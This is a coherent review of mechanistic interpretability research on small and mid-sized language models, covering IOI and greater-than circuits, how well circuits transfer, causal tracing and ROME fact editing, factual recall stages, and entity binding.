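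Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit instead of the full model, and they regard mean ablation as a reasonable alternative to patching that should give similar results. For this circuit, however, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports a faithfulness of 96% with averages and 64% with activations from single prompts. Miller and colleagues themselves suggest a milder interpretation, in which each kind of ablation tests the circuit on a slightly different task. Zero ablation, for instance, also requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name. This explains some of the disagreement between methods, but not the variation between prompts under a single method.

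Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the question into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
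- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one added at random.

The IOI circuit failed all three tests. Two circuits in models compiled from known programs passed all three, so it is possible to pass them. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness.

These standards are strict, and a circuit already known to fall 13% short of its model was unlikely to pass the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues also ran a less strict test that compares the circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it clearly captures something real about how GPT-2 small does the task.

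The circuit may not generalize to other models, even very similar ones. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose activations, when copied from another prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, needed two each. All six models had accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8%. With a stricter threshold for success, even the five models differed from one another.

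### The prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict one kind of failure. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so extra text alone was not the cause. The circuit predicted this failure correctly, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without it. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts, a behavior their analysis does not cover.

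The circuit is much worse at reproducing the mistakes GPT-2 small makes on ordinary IOI prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested the model on 100,000 such prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. It chose the right name on the other errors, which means that it usually can't be used to find out why GPT-2 small made a particular mistake.

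Enlarging the circuit recovers some of the missing errors. Adding 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the original 26 raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to 41.3% at best.

The added heads also revealed part of the cause. In many of these errors, information about the object being given changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. The researchers replaced the object information with what the added heads would have supplied if the object had been a snack, and this restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The original account gives the object no role, and the researchers do not know which property of it matters.

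In their audit *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, much lower than the original 99.3%. They describe this as within the range of the original results, but the two figures measure different things. The original figure is the share of prompts on which the model scores the right name above the other name, whereas the audit counts a prompt as correct only if the first word the model generates is the right name. A model that continues "John gave a drink to" with "the" fails the audit even if it scores "Mary" far above "John".

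Most of the audit's failures came from a single phrase. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, to look for features that were more active on failures. The strongest was labelled as relating to cryptographic keys. Removing it did not help, as it might have if the model were confusing door keys with encryption keys. Accuracy on these prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. With other random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed at 75% or higher, but different features came out as the strongest, and the cause remains unknown.

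### Against the working standard

The IOI circuit meets the first of the four conditions for a complete mechanism because it specifies a behaviour and the prompts on which the model shows it. It largely meets the fourth for new prompts that follow the same sentence patterns and that the model answers correctly.

It does not meet the second or third. It gives a detailed and well-tested account of how attention heads move information about names, but leaves the MLPs and some of the attention patterns unexplained. It predicts that repeating both names will make the model do worse, but misses most of the model's errors on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues listed many of these gaps themselves and reported that the circuit fails the hardest of their tests. Even the extension in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that recovers most of the errors adds only attention heads and leaves all 12 MLPs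 running as before.

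## How templated prompts made small-model circuits tractable

Researchers found the IOI circuit and the other well-known circuits in small language models using templated prompts, which they make by filling slots in fixed sentence patterns. These templates make circuits much easier to find.

### The greater-than task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 small should continue with a two-digit number above 32. The researchers generated 10,000 prompts from this pattern by changing the year and the noun, which they took from a list of 120 things that have a duration. The template gave them five things:

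- Minimal pairs. Changing 1732 to 1701 gives a second prompt that differs in one token. A component that favours years after 32 will now favour years after 01, so patching it from the second prompt makes the model put more probability on wrong years.
- Matching positions. Both prompts have the same number of tokens and the start year is in the same place, so each activation in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.
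- A one-token answer. GPT-2 small splits "1732" into "17" and "32". It treats some common years, such as 1700, as a single token, so the researchers left those out.
- A single score. They added up the probabilities of all the years after the start year and subtracted the probabilities of the rest. The result can range from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817.
- An average over many prompts, which assumes that the model handles all of them in the same way.

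Using these, the researchers applied path patching to find a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. At the final token, the heads attend to the start year and pass it on. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years, and MLP 11 does the same for roughly the first 50 years after the start. MLP 8 acts mostly through the other three MLPs. The score was still 0.727 when everything outside the circuit received the 1701-style prompts, but it fell to −0.366 when the circuit received those prompts and the rest of the model received the originals.

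Unlike the IOI account, this one gives the MLPs a specific job, but Hanna and colleagues say they cannot give a conclusive answer about how the MLPs do it. No single neuron can make the comparison, because each one can only strengthen or weaken a fixed pattern of output years. In MLP 10, the ten most important neurons together approximate greater-than. The model also arranges the start years in order along a curve. Removing the dimensions that contain this curve made little difference, although it had seemed a promising basis for comparing the years.

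Averaging over many prompts makes circuits easier to find. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits for single prompts, using a fast approximation to patching that scores every connection at once. They limited each circuit to 1,000 connections, about 3% of GPT-2 small's total. A circuit chosen by averaging scores over many IOI prompts recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen from one prompt's scores recovered less than 50% on average. On a single prompt, a connection that contributes little can get a high score by accident. Averaging reduces these accidental scores, but it also reduces the scores of connections that matter on only a few of the prompts.

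### Changing the prompts

The greater-than circuit also works on some other types of prompt. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on prompts about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on prompts about price ranges. On a rising series of years it recovered only 67.8%, but 90.3% after the researchers added another MLP and two more attention heads.

GPT-2 small also uses the greater-than circuit where it shouldn't. Given a sentence saying that a war ended in 1732 and started in the year "17", it still favours numbers above 32. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it answers "32" using entirely different heads and MLPs, although the circuit could have solved the problem. So the circuit does not correspond neatly to the task of comparing numbers.

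In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that should make it fail because both names repeat. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts only on the full model. The new prompts add sentences such as "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so "Mary" appears two or three times. The table shows the logit differences.

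| Appearances of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Newly found circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain, and with three Marys its faithfulness is 259%. The test itself causes this by ablating everything outside the circuit. Only "John" repeats in the original prompts, so the circuit includes connections that carry the information that "John" repeats, but none that do this for "Mary". The ablation therefore removes the information that "Mary" repeats, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time, which happens to be correct. In the full model, several heads divide their attention between the two repeated names.

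When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with ten extra connections for each extra "Mary". They call this surprisingly good generalization, which seems right for the list of heads, but the simple algorithm does not generalize. When both names are repeated, the model has to select which one to suppress, and it still ranks the right name higher about 89% of the time when "Mary" appears twice. The researchers found one clue to how it does this, a previous-token head that mostly attends to whichever name came first, and left the rest for later work.

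In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads a list such as "the medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what one box contains. Each pair of variants they compared differed in one respect, such as the number of people or which box the question is about. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to build a circuit from the top 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. The models were GPT-2 small and two mid-sized ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

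Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. Transfer depended heavily on the task. Circuits transferred both ways for all nine pairs of sequence variants, but for only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs.

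The one-way cases are hard to interpret, because one mechanism might contain the other or the two might only partly overlap. The test also counts a transfer as a failure only if the circuit scores too low, so a circuit that scored far too high, as the IOI circuit does with three Marys, would pass. The number of successes may therefore somewhat overstate how often circuits transfer.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a single faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed addition and entity-binding prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness score was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits found separately for addition and entity binding scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who treated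 the mixture as a single task could not have told from the faithfulness score that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

### Tracing prompts one at a time

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) finds circuits for individual prompts without averaging. The method starts with the components that directly raise the answer's logit and works backwards. When an attention head attends to a word, the method splits the vectors that the head compares into contributions from earlier components. It removes the most influential contributions until the head stops attending to that word, then traces where those contributions came from. The method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt.

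GPT-2 small's circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came before or after the wrong one. In Pythia-160M, another small open model, the circuits grouped by sentence wording instead. In GPT-2 small, the same name mover head appears in both groups but receives different signals. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, the name mover head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

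Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only suggestive. A language model both wrote and graded them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed the interpretability test, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a mid-sized model from Google. The method also doesn't trace what causes an MLP to send a signal.

### Circuits that differ but work alike

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how results like these can wrongly suggest that a model has a separate mechanism for each kind of prompt. In its task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and has to output the target. The researchers tested five conditions, one for each of four word-frequency bands and one that mixed all four. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each condition, in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

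The 75 circuits looked specialised, since circuits for the same band overlapped slightly but reliably more than circuits for different bands. The researchers then added the connections found for only one band to the core that all the bands shared. Depending on the model, these connections helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The researchers call this phantom specialization. They think the model has several routes for the same computation, and small differences in the input determine which ones the search happens to keep.

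Even repeating the search within one band gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits did equally well on one another's prompts. Between bands in the same model, circuits found on the rarest words scored 92.1% on the most common words, but circuits found on the most common words scored 71.7% on the rarest. The rare-word circuits probably transfer better because they are larger and contain many of the connections in the others.

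The two sets of findings are compatible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed only the words in the slots, while Rai and colleagues changed features such as the number of people or the position of the answer, which are more likely to require a different computation. Rai and colleagues also mainly tested circuits by running them on other variants, which is the test needed given the phantom specialization results. They would have learned little from comparing connections, because the median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer at all.

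The groups that Franco and colleagues found have weaker support, because they are based on overlap and the researchers did not test whether a circuit from one group works on the other's prompts. The different signals reaching the same name mover are better evidence of a real difference. They also fit the result with the extra Marys, where GPT-2 small kept using the same heads but the usual description of what those heads do no longer explained the answer. In this task, at least, a list of the important heads applies to more prompts than an explanation of the algorithm does.

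### Refusals and agent steps

Much of the interest in frontier models, the most capable ones, is in behaviours that don't fit a template. Examples include refusing a request late in a long conversation and choosing the next step when working as an agent, which runs commands or uses other tools.

Minimal pairs are the first method to fail on longer inputs. For a short request, a researcher can change "how to pick a lock" to "how to pick a melon". In a long conversation, the reason for refusing may be spread over many messages. For example, the user may have mentioned a grudge against a neighbour early on and asked innocent-looking chemistry questions ever since. If the researcher turns the grudge into a friendship, the later messages, including the model's own replies, may no longer make sense. The problem is worse for agents' tasks. If a software test passes instead of failing, the agent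 has no reason to run the next six commands, so the model would not have produced a transcript that still contains them.

Positions also stop matching, because a realistic edit usually changes the length of the text and shifts everything after the edit. Someone can reword a 15-word sentence until both versions are the same length, but this is much harder with a transcript of many thousands of tokens.

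Refusals and agent steps also lack a one-token answer. A refusal can start with "I can't", with "Sorry", or with a sympathetic paragraph that only later turns out to be a refusal. An agent's step is a whole command, often preceded by long written reasoning, and the model's computation may determine that command hundreds of tokens before its first token appears.

Without two competing tokens, there is no logit difference to use as a score. Someone has to read the full reply to judge whether it is a refusal, and several commands may be equally good next steps. A researcher can use a substitute, such as the probability that the reply starts with "I can't", but the resulting circuit explains only how the model chooses its opening words.

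Averaging requires a set of prompts that the model handles in the same way. A model might refuse one conversation because of the topic, another because of something the user revealed, and a third because it resembles a known trick. A circuit for entity binding fails when the prompt asks about the eighth box instead of the first, so refusals probably don't all share one circuit. Some natural behaviours are easier to study, such as line breaking, where the model's choice is whether the next token is a newline.

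### Attempts to do without templates

Rai and colleagues try to relax the assumption that all the prompts share a mechanism. They score every connection on each prompt, group prompts with similar scores into clusters, and look for a separate circuit in each cluster. The clustering cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, although only four of those pairs clearly ended up with different circuits. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers also had to specify the number of clusters within a task, and the method still requires a matching second prompt for every example.

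Wu and Barez looked for a circuit for one question at a time, including questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the standard method needed about a quarter of the model's connections to do better than a random selection. They noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase of a prompt sometimes worked on the original prompt when the circuit found on the original did not. By searching over paraphrases, they found circuits with 1.3% of the connections that recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question, on average.

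They also had to replace the usual faithfulness score, which assumes that the model does clearly better on the original prompt than on the altered one. On one marketing question, Llama scored 0.17 on the original and 0.39 on a version without the crucial clue. A circuit that scored 0.09 therefore got a faithfulness score of 132%, although 0.09 was lower than both of the model's scores. Their new score measures how far the circuit is from the model in either direction. The method still requires an altered version of each question and answer options to compare, and the circuit shows which connections matter but not what they do.

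Other work tries to turn ordinary datasets into something like templated prompts. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue that the difficulty of constructing prompt pairs is the main practical reason circuit research has mostly stayed with its standard tasks. Their software, CircuitKIT, can build pairs from the columns of a dataset or create the second prompt itself by swapping a name, replacing a word, or reversing who did what to whom. Before starting a search, it checks for most of what a template would provide: two prompts with the same number of tokens, a single-token answer that the model usually gets right, and a large enough logit difference.

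The automatic edits may leave safety-related prompts unchanged, so Seth and colleagues recommend that users write those pairs themselves. CircuitKIT also includes an instruction-following benchmark, but only for evaluation, because following instructions has no natural opposite to pair it with.

The researchers tested refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, using 334 pairs of harmful and benign requests. The software discarded 69 pairs because their lengths didn't match. The resulting circuit contained 256 of the model's 364 attention heads and MLPs. When the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with those from the benign requests, the circuit preserved 85% of the difference in refusal score between harmful and benign requests. When they set the activations outside the circuit to zero instead, the score on harmful requests fell below its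 normal level for benign ones, so the model leaned towards complying.

A different search method needed no pairs and could use all 334 examples. On its own, its circuit gave the right answer an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model. But both circuits contain about 70% of the units the methods could choose from, so they exclude very little of the model. The researchers fixed that proportion in advance, so a much smaller circuit may exist.

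## Factual recall in mid-sized open models

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model has to retrieve "Paris" from its parameters. The IOI circuit, by contrast, copies a name from the prompt, and entity binding works from a list in the prompt. Researchers call the Eiffel Tower the subject, "is in the city of" the relation and Paris the attribute. Most research on factual recall uses open models with one to eight billion parameters. Researchers have mapped the route that information takes through these models well, but they still can't explain how a model gets from a name to a fact.

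### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that needs no second prompt. It takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of such vectors, so the model usually loses track of what the subject is.
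3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Paris" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

The researchers traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers helped, as expected, since the model's answer comes from there. The researchers also discovered a second site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs' contribution at this token peaked at 6.6 points, while attention's peaked at only 1.6.

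Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream while holding the MLPs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the restored information must act through later MLPs. They proposed that the middle MLPs take in an encoding of the subject and output its memorised properties, which attention heads in higher layers copy to the end of the prompt. The last token of a name is a natural place for this, because "Tower" is the first token with access to all of "The Eiffel Tower".

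### Editing a fact

If the middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP's second matrix, W, as a store that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk = v. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researcher searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when the MLP outputs it, then replaces W with

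W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk), which is v*. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it keeps the values for other keys as close as possible to what they were.

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer then outranked the old one on practically all of the original prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the model still ranked the true answer above the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. The researchers took this as evidence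 that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked at 652 facts individually in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and a related method edit, yet the edits worked. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

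ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for paraphrases, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. They then tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or forcing the model to produce it despite noise, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

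Hase and colleagues still think that tracing reveals something about where a normal run carries factual information, but they consider the best place to intervene a separate question. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, propose that recall passes through several necessary stages and that an edit can succeed at one of them even if the fact is stored elsewhere. An edit might also add a signal strong enough to override the old fact. Under any of these explanations, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer normally supplies the answer.

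### Three steps from subject to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the route by blocking it. They used about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and stopped the final token from attending to chosen positions over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens cut the right answer's probability by up to 60%, and blocking the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%. The other tokens, which express the relation, mattered in earlier layers than the subject did. The researchers describe recall as three steps:

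1. Early MLPs enrich the subject's last token with many of its properties.
2. Information about the relation moves to the final token.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right property from the subject's last token.

The researchers tested the first step by converting the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores, as if it were the model's final output. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention cut it by less than 30%.

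The evidence for the third step is less complete. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, the attention output in at least one layer had the model's answer as its top token. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's last token, so the heads weren't just passing on the subject's most prominent property. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading intermediate vectors as if they were outputs is an approximation, which may explain some of the other 31.8%.

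Attention heads seem to store some facts themselves, even in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where researchers first located facts in the MLPs. The weights of a single head linked the subject to the attribute in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J.

### Adding up partial answers

The third step sounds like a database query, in which the relation selects one entry. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something less tidy in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Some attention heads read the subject and raise the logits of its properties, whatever the question. Others read the relation and raise many possible answers, whatever the subject. A third group does both, and later MLPs also raise many possible answers. With invented numbers, the Eiffel Tower prompt might work like this:

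| Contribution to the logit | Paris | France | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The two groups of heads pick out Paris only when their outputs are added together. This also explains why wrong answers of both kinds rank highly in the model's output. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one head still raises the score of "basketball". Patching the main relation-reading heads did not reduce performance on average, which supports the claim that they do not depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggest that this is less true of larger models.

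Chughtai and colleagues point out that the IOI circuit has no equivalent of the second row, because a logit difference between two names cancels out anything that raises the logits of all names.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for whole circuits instead of individual steps in GPT-2 medium and large and TinyLLaMA, which are small or only just mid-sized. For each type of fact, they set connections to zero one at a time and kept those whose removal lowered the right answer's probability by more than a set threshold. On the facts used to build the circuits in GPT-2 medium, the right answer was among the full model's top ten tokens 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the circuits.

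On new facts, the circuits averaged 47%, slightly better than the full model's 44%. For the country of a landmark, the circuit scored 36% and the full model 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components lowers the full model's scores. That may be so, but a circuit that outscores the model is less faithful to it. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of fact. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, the circuit scored 13% and the model 93%.

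### An attempt to read the lookup

None of this explains how the MLPs turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this step neuron by neuron in Pythia-2.8B. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

For athletes whose names have two tokens, attention in the first two layers copies the first name to the surname's position. MLP layers 2 to 6, which contain about 50,000 neurons, then turn the sum of the two names into a vector from which a linear formula can extract the sport. These five layers alone gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. This narrowed the problem to explaining what the five layers do.

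To recognize a full name, the layers need something like a logical AND, which a single neuron can compute as ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. Adding up evidence from each name isn't enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but swapping their surnames gives Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, and the total evidence for the two pairs is the same. An additive detector that accepts both real players must therefore accept at least one of the invented ones.

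The team at Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses about how the layers do this. On the first, many neurons each compute such an AND directly from the names and output everything the model knows about the athlete. Three results contradicted it:

- Cutting the connections between the five MLPs damaged performance, although the neurons should have been working in parallel.
- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The researchers compared nine facts, and only two of them, both years, showed even a moderate correlation.
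- In the median neuron that directly affected the answer, only about 23% of the AND-like response came from the neuron's own activation function. Earlier layers had already computed the rest.

The second hypothesis is that the first few layers scramble each name into a distinctive code without using any knowledge of sport, and later layers look the code up. If so, the sport should not be predictable from the scrambling layers. But predictions improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLPs did partly break up the additive structure of the names, as the hypothesis requires, so a weaker version may be true, but the researchers found it very hard to test.

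One neuron did have a recognisable role. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. In other text, it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues stopped trying to interpret the lookup after six or seven person-months of work. They suspected that it might be impossible, though they could not rule out that a better approach would work. They now recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box that converts a name into a list of properties, and studying how later layers use those properties. They also count the failure as evidence against the goal of fully reverse-engineering a model.

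### Does a lookup table have steps to explain?

Google DeepMind's argument for that suspicion is that, by definition, no general property of the inputs helps to predict the answer in a pure memorisation task. Knowing LeBron James's team, for example, doesn't help anyone to guess Donovan Mitchell's. A circuit explanation works by finding general properties of the inputs in the intermediate steps. Without any to find, the most anyone can say about a neuron is how active it is for each example, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. A full description of the neurons is therefore another lookup table.

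The argument holds for pure memorisation, but real facts usually follow some patterns. The researchers note that a surname alone predicts an athlete's sport better than chance. Facts are also correlated, since a basketball team implies a sport and usually a country, and a model can save space by storing related facts together. These patterns could produce meaningful intermediate steps. They wouldn't explain most of the athlete results, however, because the model is much more accurate than it would be if it only guessed from them.

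A better objection is that one can understand how a storage system works even if its entries follow no pattern, just as one can understand a phone book without a theory of surnames. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for building MLPs that store facts, instead of searching for facts in trained ones. If trained models used a similar scheme, researchers could explain the lookup without finding a meaning for every neuron. The DeepMind team also considered this kind of explanation, but each hypothesis they ruled out had many close variants, and they had no efficient way to search through them.

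### Recall in newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on newer model families, using 100 facts per model. GPT and LLaMA models again showed the effect in early MLPs, but early attention mattered more in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the early MLP site in all four models it tested, including a Qwen model in which early attention made a secondary contribution. The MLP site seems to be common, but how much it contributes to recall varies between models.

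Hochman and colleagues examined the first of Geva's three steps more closely, using 2,000 facts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the subject's representation at successively later layers until the model could answer correctly. On average, this happened at layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. They then searched for a minimal set of layers that the subject had to pass through. Counting the initial embedding, these sets averaged 5.9 layers in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, and 79% of Qwen's sets skipped at least one layer.

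For more than 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found a second working set of layers, usually longer and deeper. The researchers don't know whether the models use these alternatives in normal operation.

Other tokens evidently extract some information from the subject before its representation is fully enriched. When the later layers were given the finished representation but everything before it was replaced with activations for another subject, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%.

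The models also don't seem to identify the subject first and then look up its properties. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) deliberately simplifies recall by illustrating it with a single "Michael Jordan" feature whose weights lead directly to facts about him. Hochman and colleagues tried to recover the subject's full name from each layer on the main path by inserting that layer's activation into another prompt. They recovered the name from at least one layer for only 12.9% of subjects in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen, though the method may miss identities that the model encodes in another form.

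Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to identify the relation from each attention head's output just before the model produces the answer. In four LLaMA and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters, the classifiers picked the right relation out of five about 90% of the time. Accuracy was about 65% when they used only what the heads had taken from the subject's last token. This shows that the heads' outputs contain the relation, but not that the model uses it the way the classifiers do.

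### How much of recall meets the standard

The second and third steps come closest to the working standard. Interventions in several models support the claim that information travels from the relation and the subject to the final token, and researchers can say what many of the attention heads along this route contribute. But they can see extraction for only about two-thirds of the facts in GPT-2 XL. The first step fails the second condition outright, because researchers know roughly which layers do the lookup but not how they do it.

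Researchers have paid little attention to the third condition, predicting failures. Meng, Geva, Hochman and their colleagues all studied facts that the model gets right. Yao and colleagues also examined wrong answers, and found that the head that should move the attribute to the final token was either missing from the circuit or carrying the wrong information. This finding shows where some errors appear, but doesn't predict which facts a model will get wrong. Longer chains of recall, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, involve more than one lookup to explain.

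## Entity binding and multiple-choice answering in mid-sized models

Binding means keeping track of which things in a prompt go together, such as which item is in which box in "the apple is in box A, the pen is in box B". Unlike the IOI task, it requires a model to represent pairs. Most research on how binding works has used open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked mainly with LLaMA-30b, which has about 30 billion parameters. A typical prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, called a binding ID. Alice and France get tag 0, and Bob and Thailand get tag 1. To answer, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tags are vectors,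 and the model simply adds them:

activation at "France" = vector for France + vector for tag 0

This account makes two predictions that are easy to test. First, if researchers replace the activation at "France" with one from another prompt in which Germany is the first country, the model should place Alice in Berlin, since the new activation contains Germany and tag 0. The model did this. Second, the location of the activations shouldn't matter. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that attention heads use, so that Alice's and Bob's activations appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed.

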